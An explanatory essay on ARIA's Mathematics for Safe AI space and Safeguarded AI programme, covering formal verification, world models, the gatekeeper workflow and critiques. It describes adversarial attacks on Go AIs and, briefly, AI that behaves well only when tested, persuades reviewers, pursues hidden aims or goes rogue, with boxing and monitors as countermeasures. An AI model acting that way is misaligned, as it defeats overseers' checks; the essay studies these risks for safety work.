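# ARIA's Mathematics for Safe AI opportunity space and the place of Safeguarded AI's theory area, TA1.1

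## How ARIA links opportunity spaces, programmes and technical areas

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds scientific research with a high chance of failure but large benefits if it works. In November 2023 it published a short document arguing that mathematical proof, together with scientific models of the world, could make powerful AI systems safe. The document described what ARIA calls an opportunity space, later named Mathematics for Safe AI. A £59m research programme, Safeguarded AI, grew out of that space, and in April 2024 ARIA opened the programme's first funding call, for its theory area, TA1.1. How closely TA1.1 follows from the beliefs in the 2023 document depends first on what ARIA means by a space, a programme and a technical area, and on how strong a connection it claims between them.

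### The agency and its layers

Parliament created ARIA through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, which allows the agency to give particular weight to work that could bring significant benefits but carries a high risk of failure. ARIA is modelled on DARPA, the US military's research agency, but has a civilian remit, as the Cambridge computer scientist Martin Kleppmann noted in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (2026).

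ARIA passes much of this freedom on to its Programme Directors, whom it hires for a limited term to find a promising area and fund work in it. In an early newsletter, ARIA said it was betting on their creativity and intrinsic motivation, and it asked each founding director to start by defining an opportunity space. The director then picks a narrower goal inside the space, argues for it in a public programme thesis, and chooses and steers the teams. The Board acts as a check on this freedom. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*, the chair describes the Board's task as supporting the appetite for risk while scrutinising how and why the agency spends its funds. David Dalrymple, widely known as davidad, was the founding director behind Mathematics for Safe AI and wrote both the space document and the first Safeguarded AI thesis. Nora Ammann now directs the programme.

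An opportunity space is a broad area that ARIA believes could yield breakthroughs, described through a few beliefs and supporting observations. A programme is a funded portfolio of projects within a space, worth between £10m and £100m according to ARIA's *Funding*. Safeguarded AI is further divided into technical areas, which are numbered and have their own aims and calls. TA1 covers languages and tools, and TA1.1 is its theory part. The smallest unit is the project, run by a person or team that ARIA calls a Creator; TA1.1 has 22 of them. Not every programme has technical areas. For example, Scaling Trust, a £49.8m programme on secure dealings between AI agents, divides its work into tracks.

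### What a space must show, and what a programme must show

Under ARIA's criteria, an opportunity space should be important if true, meaning it could lead to a significant new capability for society. It should also be under-explored, meaning that it gets less attention than its possible impact deserves, and the time should be right for new people, ideas or money to make a difference.

The newsletter illustrated these criteria with Programme Director Jenny Read's opportunity space on robotics. Better robots would matter because the share of people aged 65 and over will triple between 2000 and 2100, causing labour shortages. Progress in sensing and computation has improved robot brains, but robot bodies lag behind and are under-explored. The time is right because advances in materials, control and manufacturing have made new designs possible.

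ARIA sets different tests for a programme, which should seek to unlock a scientific or technical capability that changes the perception of what is possible or valuable, that could catalyse massive social and economic returns, and that is unlikely to come about without ARIA. These are ARIA's general tests, not Dalrymple's own, and they appear at the start of his 2024 thesis, Ammann's 2026 thesis, and *Scaling Trust*, the thesis of the neighbouring ARIA programme.

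ARIA applies the two sets of criteria to different things. An opportunity space is a claim about a field, and "important if true" lets ARIA back a claim that may well be false. A programme is a plan to build something, and it has to change other people's minds about what can be built, which in practice requires a demonstration. The criteria differ most in that a space must be "under-explored", while a programme must be "unlikely without ARIA". A field can have too few researchers overall while one capability in it will be developed whatever ARIA does. That capability would fail the criteria for programmes even though the space meets the criteria for spaces.

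None of the programme tests requires a programme to follow from the beliefs of its space. That would be hard to test, because a space leaves many choices open. Someone could accept everything in Read's case for better robot bodies and still not know whether to fund hands or legs. ARIA funds both, through separate programmes on robot dexterity and robot locomotion. The locomotion programme requires an order-of-magnitude improvement in how robots move, and the improvement must come from hardware, not software. A director chose that requirement, which does not follow from the three claims about ageing, brains and materials. Dalrymple's beliefs are similarly compatible with programmes other than Safeguarded AI.

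### Four terms, and a hot-water tank

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the steps, that a system has a stated property. Take a hot-water tank whose controller reads a thermometer once a minute and switches the heater on if the reading is below 55°C and off otherwise. An engineer can test the controller by running it for some weeks and seeing whether the water gets too hot. To verify it, the engineer needs three more things.

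One is a *world model*, a mathematical description of the part of reality in which the system will act. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) requires such a model to define a set of possible states and how they change. For the tank, the state is the water temperature. The engineer might assume that the heater warms the water by at most 1°C a minute, that the water never warms with the heater off, and that the thermometer is never wrong by more than 2°C.

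Next comes a *specification*, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Here it could be that the water never goes above 60°C.

The last is a *proof certificate*, evidence for a claim in a form that a small, trusted program can check, even if the evidence was hard to find. For the tank, the certificate can be a single number, 58. The checker only has to confirm that water at or below 58°C now will still be at or below 58°C in a minute. If the heater is on, the reading was below 55°C, so the true temperature was below 57°C and cannot pass 58°C within the minute. If the heater is off, the water does not warm. This proves that a tank that starts cold never reaches 60°C, which tests could not do because they cannot cover every possible day.

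The number 58 is quick to find, but finding its equivalent for a neural network that runs a power grid may take an enormous search. Ammann's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, proposes leaving the search to AI and keeping the checker small and trusted. Nobody then has to trust the AI that found the certificate, because a bad certificate fails the check.

Specifications for real systems usually limit the probability of a failure, because parts such as thermometers can break. Dalrymple's example in the 2024 thesis is a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. Suppose that, in the tank's model, the chance of the thermometer going out of tolerance in a given year is at most one in 20,000. The argument from 58 holds in every other case, so the yearly chance of overheating is also at most one in 20,000,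 which meets a yearly limit of one in 10,000.

However, the guarantee applies only to the model of the tank. If limescale makes the thermometer read 6°C too low, the water can still pass 60°C even though the proof remains valid. A proof about an AI system in the world has the same weakness on a much larger scale, which is why the world model is so important in ARIA's plan.

### From "emerge" to "lives in"

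ARIA has described the link between its layers in several ways, and the wording has loosened over time. The space appeared on 23 November 2023 in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), which presented it as an early space from which ARIA believed that one or more programmes "can emerge". ARIA later shortened the space's name. The renamed text, Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, says that programmes "will emerge", but keeps the three beliefs word for word and the version number at 1.0. The stronger verb matters little, because the newsletter had already said that funding opportunities "will emerge" from spaces in general, and the renamed document linked to a programme thesis that ARIA had by then published.

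That thesis came out in February 2024, and Dalrymple described it as "derived from" the opportunity space. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the TA1.1 call of 11 April 2024, described the call as "derived from" the programme thesis and placed the thesis "in" the space. ARIA therefore claimed to have derived TA1.1 directly only from the thesis. TA1.1 is linked to the space's beliefs through the thesis, so that link depends on how well the thesis follows from them.

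By 2026, ARIA no longer described the programme as derived from the opportunity space. In *Safeguarded AI*, its list of funded projects, the agency wrote that the programme "sits within" the space, and Ammann wrote that her thesis "lives in" it. These phrases mean only that the programme fits in the space, whereas derivation would mean that its conclusions follow from the earlier text, which a reader could check. Ammann had reason to prefer the weaker wording, since she was writing after ARIA redirected the programme in November 2025, and about a space that someone else had defined. The change may also be only one of house style.

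The published order puts the beliefs first and the programme second, but it seems likely that some of the reasoning ran the other way, from a programme Dalrymple already wanted to the beliefs that would support it. He wrote the beliefs and the programme thesis within about three months of each other, and the space document's reading list includes two pieces about his own plans that predate the opportunity space. One is on his "bold plan for alignment", and the other lists core AI safety problems and how he hoped to solve them. This does not make the beliefs wrong or the derivation invalid, but it means that the close fit between the two documents is weak evidence that anyone starting from the beliefs would have arrived at the same programme.

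### Opportunity seeds: the other route to funding

ARIA also funds work in an opportunity space directly, through opportunity seeds. These are grants of up to £500,000 for speculative research that fits the space but falls outside its programmes. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* listed 15 seeds, which show how wide a range of work was compatible with the space's beliefs. Daniel Murfet of the research group Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to the safety of AI agents. A team at the forecasting company Metaculus works on automated risk calculations. Mike Dodds and Ledah Casburn of the software firm Galois are building a large benchmark for the formal verification of software. Their project would have been a poor fit for TA1.1, where ARIA asked for theory and was not yet looking for people to build software.

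Several researchers hold both a seed and a TA1.1 grant. Vanessa Kosoy has a seed for a "learning-theoretic AI alignment research agenda" and a TA1.1 project called "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". Sam Staton of Oxford works in TA1.1 on categorical probability, an abstract algebra of random processes, and shares a seed on using neural networks to write probabilistic programs. Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham works in TA1.1 on supermartingale certificates, a type of proof certificate for systems that involve chance, and shares a seed with Edoardo Manino of Manchester on verifying AI safety at the hardware level.

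Titles are weak evidence of how far two projects overlap, but Giacobbe's two projects are plainly different. Kosoy's look like one line of research with two sources of funding. If so, the topic alone did not decide which route a project took. The two kinds of grant also carry different obligations. A seed holder pursues a question for its own sake, whereas ARIA expected TA1.1 Creators to contribute to one common definition of the programme's languages, discuss any change of problem with the Programme Director, and let their peers rate how well they collaborated. The opportunity space's beliefs were enough on their own to get this sort of mathematics funded, and the programme gave 22 teams a reason to make their mathematics fit together.

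### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 3 August 2026, ARIA replaced its 14 opportunity spaces with seven, as The Sociable reported in *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026). ARIA merged Mathematics for Safe AI and another space, Collective Flourishing, into Trust Everything, Everywhere, which had existed under that name for a year.

Kathleen Fisher, who became chief executive in February 2026 after running an office at DARPA, gave the reasons in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*. Two cohorts of Programme Directors had launched 15 programmes and funded more than 200 teams, and their work in seemingly separate areas kept converging on the same technologies and engineering problems. Broader spaces would let several directors work side by side. Fisher also wanted spaces defined by the end state they could make possible rather than by a discipline or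 technique. "Mathematics for Safe AI" was one of ARIA's clearest examples of a space named after its technique.

Two ARIA-funded projects give some support to Fisher's point about convergence. Safeguarded AI funded work by Kleppmann's collaborators on Automerge, a tool for merging different people's changes to shared data. Kleppmann then announced a £2.4m grant through Scaling Trust for a new cryptography centre in October 2026. Scaling Trust is now in the same opportunity space as Safeguarded AI.

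The reorganisation also changed the job of a Programme Director. New directors used to spend their first months defining a space before building programmes in it. From the third cohort on, they choose among existing spaces. Unlike Dalrymple, who wrote the beliefs from which he derived a programme, his successors will work from beliefs that they may have agreed to but did not write.

ARIA stated in a note on its catalogue entry for Dalrymple (2023) that the beliefs and observations behind Mathematics for Safe AI "still hold", that its remit continues in full inside the new space, and that no active funding had changed. The funding claim is specific and easy to check, but the claim about beliefs is harder to assess because ARIA gave no reasons for it. ARIA's entry for Collective Flourishing has a note that opens in the same words, so this looks more like standard text for a merged space than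 the result of a new review of the evidence on AI.

The new space also addresses a different problem. Dalrymple began with AI systems powerful enough to threaten civilisation, and proposed certifying them with world models and proofs. The first version of *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, by the Programme Director Alex Obadia (2025), began with commerce. In the full text, ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025), the problem is that encryption and digital signatures support a £24 trillion digital economy but do not extend to the physical world, where people may soon print medicines from a file or send a robot on errands. Formal reasoning is central there too, but its purpose is to let parties who distrust each other do business.

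The second version, *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (Obadia and Ammann, 2026), broadened the scope again. It identified trust itself as the bottleneck to "collective flourishing" and proposed a mixture of scientific, technological and institutional building blocks as the remedy. The abstract mentions neither proof nor world models, which were the whole answer in Dalrymple's abstract. One of the new beliefs, as quoted by The Sociable, is that many hard trade-offs, such as security against freedom, come from limits in present technology and institutions, and that the right building blocks can remove them. A supporter of Safeguarded AI could argue that verified software is one such building block. But the programme cannot have come from this space, because ARIA issued the TA1.1 call more than a year before the space's first version existed.

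The newest seeds extend the wider frame to other questions. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* lists eleven in Obadia's portfolio, on questions such as whether a machine part can carry internal markers that prove its origin, and whether a living organism can keep a signature in its genome as it reproduces and mutates.

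## The three beliefs behind Mathematics for Safe AI

Dalrymple wrote each of the three beliefs as a claim about the world, followed by an arrow and a recommendation for ARIA or society. Someone can accept all three claims and still reject all three recommendations, so each step from claim to recommendation needs its own argument.

### AI is powerful, so its behaviour needs certifying

ARIA believes that future AI systems will be powerful enough to transform or threaten civilisation. It recommends developing as-yet-unproven technologies that can certify that cyber-physical AI systems will bring the intended benefits and avoid harm.

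Dalrymple's evidence in 2023 was mostly testimony. He cited researchers and company heads who had acknowledged that AI might cause human extinction, and quoted OpenAI's admission that it had no way to control a potentially superintelligent system. He also included a chart of more than a dozen benchmarks, and AI had overtaken typical human performance on most of them. This evidence supports the claim, which has held up well, but is not relevant to the recommendation.

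Concluding from AI's power that certification is necessary takes at least two more assumptions. One is that no easier route to safety exists. If developers could reliably train AI systems to be good, certificates would be useful but not necessary. The other is that the people building dangerous systems would use the certificates. A certified controller in one country's power grid does not restrain an uncertified AI agent somewhere else. The 2023 document doesn't mention this second assumption, but Dalrymple acknowledged it in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He said that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 rested on the premise that international coordination would get every actor with enough computing power to follow his method or an equivalent one.

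*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper that came out six months after the beliefs, gives the fullest defence of certification. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper compares AI with aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Makers of these products must show that they are safe before anyone may use them, and AI may soon be at least as safety-critical. This is a good argument that somebody should require certificates. It also shows how much the plan depends on institutions, because regulators enforce the rules in those industries.

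### Move 37 and the cyclic attack

The next belief is that testing will not be reliable enough to certify AI systems, because they may anticipate and exploit states of the world "beyond human experience or comprehension", and that mathematical proof offers a better foundation. Dalrymple illustrated this with two games of Go.

In one game of Go, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the former world champion Lee Se-dol and shocked professional players with an inventive move, move 37. In another, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used a trick called the cyclic attack to beat a program considered even stronger than AlphaGo.

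A Go player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker lets the program form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, and meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside. A human would notice the danger and rescue the ring, but the program does not detect it until the attacker is one move away from capturing the whole ring, and then it loses the game.

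In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found the trick by training a program purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. It first found that it could lure KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained the attacker again, and it found the cyclic attack.

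The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness.

Later defences have only partly closed the hole. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

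- KataGo's developer had been adding cyclic positions to its training since December 2022. The updated program defended well against the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns to train against each other. The last defender beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker won 42% of games at the same search setting. A fresh attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% when the defender searched only 512 positions.
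- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. Cyclic attacks beat that too.

These results are strong evidence that excellent average performance can hide a failure that an amateur would avoid. They are weaker evidence against testing itself, because the researchers found the flaw by testing. Ordinary tests, which count a program's wins against strong opponents, had missed it. A deliberate search for weaknesses found it and then found another, but such a search cannot show that none are left.

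Dalrymple also made the statistical argument that benchmarks rest on assumptions that are sound only for an infinitely large test set. This is too strong, since finite tests can support numerical limits on failure rates. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. If the car's true failure rate were one per million miles, it would have about a 37% chance of such a run, so the run is weak evidence that the rate is lower. Three million miles without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per million miles.

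Their better point is that the limit applies only while the world resembles the test. Once human drivers are used to driverless cars, they might drive more aggressively around them. An AI system that can tell when it is being tested is a worse case, because it could behave well only during tests, and more test miles would not help.

### From doubts about testing to proof

Even if testing cannot certify powerful AI, proof may not be able to either. In Go, for example, the rules are a complete and exact world model, and "win the game" is an exact specification. Still, as Wang and colleagues note, optimal play is intractable in a game with about 10^172 possible states, so any practical program must have weak spots. The argument for proof must therefore also assume that proofs are feasible for the systems people care about.

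Dalrymple's evidence for feasibility was that formal methods had begun to work on neural networks with more than 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. These methods typically prove narrow properties, for example that a slight change to a photograph will not change the label a network gives it. Proving that a network never harms anyone would be very different, and Dalrymple conceded in the last of his observations that formally verifying fully general AI "may be impossible". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) had already quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a general AI would keep to its original goal, except for a fictitious one needing infeasible amounts of computing power.

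The concession moves the proof from the AI system to what it designs, such as a power-grid controller. Dalrymple suggested using general AI to help write precise problem specifications and then to produce solutions that can be certified. This approach avoids the worst of the feasibility problem and makes the 100-million-parameter result less important than it looked in 2023. Ammann's early 2025 essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely agrees with a critic that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about, and says that her approach does not try to give guarantees about them.

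Dalrymple and colleagues also loosened the requirement for proof. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a specification and a verifier. The model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and society should ideally settle the specification by collective deliberation. The guarantee may be a proof, a limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes exact given unlimited computing time. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier tests the system and can calculate how much the tests have left uncovered. The scale therefore includes both rigorous testing and proof, which the 2023 belief had treated as opposed.

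The paper's historical argument also fits this looser version better. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and deeper theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved that with calculations and safety margins, mostly without machine-checked proofs, so the example supports the use of models more clearly than the use of proof.

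### World models that people can audit

The last and most ambitious belief is that people will eventually be able to build mathematically robust models that humans can audit and that "comprehensively capture" the physical phenomena and social affordances behind human flourishing. Social affordances are, roughly, what people and institutions enable one another to do. The recommendation is to start building such models now.

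The word "eventually" makes the claim easy to accept but weakens the case for starting now. If AI will soon be able to write these models cheaply, a funder might do better to wait. Starting now makes sense if partial models are useful along the way, or if some of the work, such as designing a common language for models or having experts check them, is too slow to leave until the models are urgently needed. Both conditions seem plausible, but neither follows from the claim.

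Dalrymple's evidence was that AI had begun to improve scientific models. He cited AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that greatly sped up the discovery of protein structures, and work on cancer and fusion energy. These are real advances in prediction and control, but neither AlphaFold nor the fusion work is the kind of model he was asking for. AlphaFold is a large neural network that nobody can audit line by line, and the fusion paper is about controlling the magnets that hold a plasma in place.

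He gave a better argument in the Cognitive Revolution interview. Successful scientific theories have tended to be short, so people might be able to read the assumptions behind a proof even if the proof is far too complicated for anyone to follow. He imagined thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing those assumptions with AI assistance. He said such a model might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, but stressed that it is not a simulator and could not forecast the weather 15 years ahead.

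This is persuasive for physics and for machines people have designed, but much less so for people, for whom no short theory is known. Dalrymple and colleagues call it "dubious to presuppose" that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, partly because such a model would itself amount to a general AI. This is surprisingly blunt, given the belief's claim about social affordances.

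Their way round the problem is to have the model list everything a person might do and require the proof to hold in every case, so that nobody has to predict what people will do. In the hot-water tank example, the engineer doesn't know when anyone will want a bath, so the model allows the hot tap to be open or shut in any given minute. Opening it lets cold water into the tank, which can only cool it, so the limit of 58°C holds either way. But people can do much more than open taps. If the model must also allow for someone rewiring the heater, no controller will pass, and if it leaves the rewiring out, the guarantee doesn't cover a house where it happens.

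### Does a proof about a model say anything about the world?

Critics raise this difficulty against the whole approach, since any proof can fail in practice, as the tank's proof did once limescale built up.

One of the three replies Dalrymple and colleagues offer is that any safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but explicit assumptions can still be false. Another is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems because humans might not be able to audit the AI's model, and a safety proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

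The most useful reply is to include the uncertainty in the calculation. Let ε be the largest chance that the model is wrong in any one step. Something proved safe over n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If a step is one minute and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 99.9% over a day but only about 59% over a year. The proof cannot provide ε, so somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world. The approach therefore still depends on the empirical work it was meant to improve on.

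Ammann's answer is partly to make guarantees for short periods and renew them. A monitor compares the running system with the model's predictions, and if they diverge, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. She also argues that a model has to be sound but need not be complete. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature.

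In a comment under Ammann's essay, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and said it was laughable to claim that models could be both sound and informative enough to be useful. He liked the idea of run-time monitoring, but argued that it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. Monitoring still seems useful, because a guarantee that depends on a model is more reliable when something checks the model. But he is right that the word "guaranteed" is then too strong.

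The two sides disagree most about biology. According to one critique that Ammann answers, predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that the models being asked for would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replied that simulating the whole body is unnecessary. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she said, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and rule out every pairing that could let the virus in. This check would err on the side of caution and wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. She accepts that even this is beyond present abilities. It also covers only infection, and a DNA sequence can do harm in other ways, such as by coding for a toxin.

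Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggested a simpler approach in the same discussion. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine refuses everything else. This looks more promising because people make the hard biological judgement and the proof only has to cover a property of the machine. The machine's hardware still has to match its description, but modelling the hardware is a far smaller problem than modelling the human body.

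The defenders have in effect narrowed their claims. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which ARIA's document cites, states that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". By 2025 Ammann was saying that the approach suits well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains. She did not think it promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. One commenter then asked what share of economically valuable work would be left if AI were limited to tasks with provably correct and unique answers. Dalrymple gave a figure of 5 to 12% of GDP in the Cognitive Revolution interview. That is a rough guess, and although it is a large amount of money, it covers a small part of what people want AI for.

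### Which observations have gone out of date

The evidence about Go has held up, and the work on defences has strengthened it. The evidence that formal methods were neglected has held up less well. In 2023 Dalrymple reported that fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mentioned keywords related to proof or similar methods, with about 30 such papers that year compared with more than 1,000 on large language models. The keyword count was already a crude measure of neglect, since a field can also be small because it is hard.

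Since then, AI has become much better at writing formal proofs. Ammann reported in early 2025 that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems stated in formal language, had risen from 26% to 63% in about a year. AI provers have since moved well beyond competition problems into research mathematics. Verified software has also advanced. Ammann cited seL4, a small operating-system core with a full formal proof, but such projects had taken enormous amounts of expert labour. By the time of the Cognitive Revolution interview, Amazon's cloud business had a verified hypervisor, the software that keeps different customers' programs separate. Dalrymple expected large numbers of AI agents to produce verified software for phones and web browsers too.

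This progress makes the belief about proof more plausible but the field less neglected, so the field meets one of ARIA's criteria for an opportunity space better and another less well. AI improves quickly at proofs because a computer can check each attempt. But a computer can't check whether a world model matches the world, or whether a specification says what people meant, so the belief about world models has gained much less plausibility.

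### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple, who wrote the beliefs, said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that in 2022 he had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 70-something per cent, and that he now put it below 5%.

Go played a part in Dalrymple's original pessimism. AlphaGo had learned from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero started with none and became stronger. To him this suggested that an AI system could become extremely capable without picking up anything human. He changed his mind because a series of language models, beginning in 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4, seemed to him to be growing wiser as well as more capable. He also cites experiments in which training a model on insecure computer code made it behave badly in unrelated ways. He takes these to mean that a model's good traits are linked to one another, as are its bad ones, so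 training in one virtue should strengthen the others.

His view of formal verification has changed less. He still thinks the technical plan could work, but no longer thinks it can be the main defence. In 2022 he expected it to take five to ten years, and he now says it would have needed to be ready already. He has also given up on the coordination it relied on. He cites a report from late 2025 that China had begun a huge effort to make its own advanced chip-making equipment, which he thinks left neither side with enough reason to slow down. He would still favour a pause of about 12 years if humanity could agree on one. Otherwise, he expects some AI systems to go rogue and many others to be trustworthy. He wants the trustworthy ones to use formal proofs to show each other that their work is sound, so that they can band together in defence.

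A 5% chance of catastrophe is still enough to support the claim that AI could threaten civilisation. The recommendation to certify has less support, because Dalrymple now thinks ordinary training may produce mostly good systems without a certificate. His new optimism fits even less well with the belief about testing. It rests largely on his own long conversations with models, evidence he calls "radically empirical" and says he cannot pass on. If AI systems can exploit situations beyond human comprehension, a private conversation is among the easier tests for them to pass. Dalrymple does tell listeners not to adopt his confidence just because he says so.

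## How the Safeguarded AI programme was built on those beliefs

The three beliefs support using certificates, proofs and auditable world models, but they do not cover how to produce them or why anyone racing to build powerful AI would use them. Dalrymple addressed both points in the first Safeguarded AI thesis, which ARIA published in February 2024. He proposed a precise form of guarantee and a workflow for producing it, and argued from game theory that even rivals could have reason to adopt it. ARIA has since cancelled part of the workflow and stopped relying on rivals to agree.

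### A limit for every starting condition

Developers have two main ways of checking an AI model before release, and Dalrymple found both inadequate in ARIA's 2024 thesis. In an evaluation, testers ask the model a finite set of questions to estimate how often it gives unsafe answers, and the developer releases it if the rate is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst answers they can, and the developer releases the model if they find nothing unsafe.

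As in Go, tests can reveal a flaw but cannot show that none are left. Users may phrase requests in ways the testers did not try, or run the model inside other software that calls it repeatedly, which exposes it to many more situations. Red-teamers can be more inventive, but they work slowly and cannot try everything.

Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form instead:

*For every starting condition C in a family I, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p%.*

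The outcome here is the whole course of events after deployment rather than a single answer, and the family can be infinite. An evaluation of the hot-water tank might test starting temperatures of 20°C and 40°C, whereas the proof based on the number 58 covers every starting temperature up to 58°C.

A limit on the risk in every condition is also stricter than the same limit on the average risk. Suppose a controller is safe in 999 of 1,000 starting conditions and always causes an accident in the other one. An evaluation that sampled the conditions evenly would put the failure rate at about 0.1%, so the controller would pass a limit of 1%. But it would fail Dalrymple's test, because the probability of an accident in one condition is 100%.

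Somebody still has to choose I and p. Dalrymple asked for "plausible" conditions, so the people who build the world model must decide which conditions are too implausible to include, as with the rewired heater.

### The gatekeeper, step by step

Dalrymple called his workflow a gatekeeper. It starts from a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models available. Developers make several copies of it and train them for different jobs.

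1. One copy discusses risks and benefits with groups of people and turns what they decide into proposed changes to the specification.
2. Other copies propose changes to the world model, working from conversations with scientists, published papers or raw data. People audit every change to the model or the specification, much as programmers review each other's code.
3. Developers train a more powerful copy to do the actual task, such as balancing a power grid, in a way that makes its behaviour easy to verify.
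4. AI searches for a proof that this system meets the specification in every starting condition, and writes the proof out as a certificate.
5. A proof checker, itself formally verified, tests the certificate. The operator deploys the system only if the certificate passes.

Dalrymple limited the copies that talk to people to roughly human ability, but allowed the task system and the proof search to be "strongly superhuman". This is probably because a very capable AI might persuade a reviewer to accept a bad assumption, whereas persuasion can't affect whether a proof passes a proof checker.

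ARIA's April 2025 call for the original TA2 described further precautions. The powerful AI would stay in a secure box, and its certificate would have to show that its solution was unique as well as correct. Uniqueness presumably matters because an AI that could choose among many acceptable solutions might pick one that served a hidden aim.

Proving everything in advance may be too hard for a complicated system, so the thesis also allows for a simple backup controller, like the one in Ammann's later answer to critics. Before each action, a verifier checks that the backup could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already shown that it can make the system safe. For the tank, the backup could switch the heater off.

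None of this protects steps 1 and 2, where people may still approve a wrong world model.

### Three objections and three technical areas

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and gave each one an objection to refute:

- TA1, then called Scaffolding, took on the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. It would build a tool with which experts who are not mathematicians could write models and specifications. The models would also connect, so that a lockdown in a model of an epidemic would change demand in a model of the power grid.
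- The original TA2, Machine Learning, took on the claim that AI with proven safety could not compete economically. It would train a controller for a complex system, in simulation, that had a proven limit on risk and still beat uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience.
- The original TA3, Applications, took on the claim that nobody would adopt such systems even if they worked. It would get at least one organisation to run one in production.

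The objection about specification concerns the same question as the belief about world models. The objections about competition and adoption are economic, and the three beliefs do not address them. Taking them seriously was probably the thesis's most important addition, because certifying a system does little good if nobody buys it.

The choice of applications made the test easier, however. Dalrymple looked for areas where scientists already broadly agree on how things work and where small differences in starting conditions do not make predictions unreliable, though his list of candidates also included weather prediction, a standard example of sensitivity to starting conditions. Areas that meet these criteria are sensible places to begin, but a success there would be weak evidence about domains without an agreed science. He nevertheless expected a convincing demonstration in a single narrow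 domain to produce a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees was viable, but success with a power grid alone could hardly justify such a general conclusion.

TA1 would publish its work openly, but the original TA2 would keep most of its results secret, because a method that makes AI reliably meet any specification would also work for a malicious one.

Dalrymple loosened the plan before ARIA had funded any of the machine learning. In an August 2024 revision, ARIA changed the thesis's subtitle from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "Constructing safety by design". The revision let the original TA2 use estimates that become exact only with unlimited computing time, provided they included a search for worst cases. That corresponds to level 7 on the scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one level below where strong guarantees begin. The revision also moved the work on how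 society should set acceptable risks from the secretive TA2 to TA1, as TA1.4.

### A race with two stable outcomes

Dalrymple's larger hope for the programme was that rival developers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees until the danger from rogue AI had passed. This could happen if scientists came to agree that AI with guarantees could end that danger within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. An appendix to ARIA's 2024 thesis supports this argument with a game-theoretic model.

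Two players race to develop AI, and each chooses a safe design or a mainstream one. Winning with mainstream AI that behaves well is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to both players. The other assumptions are:

- Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50%, and safe AI with probability 0.6%.
- Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. A safe player beats a mainstream player only 5% of the time.
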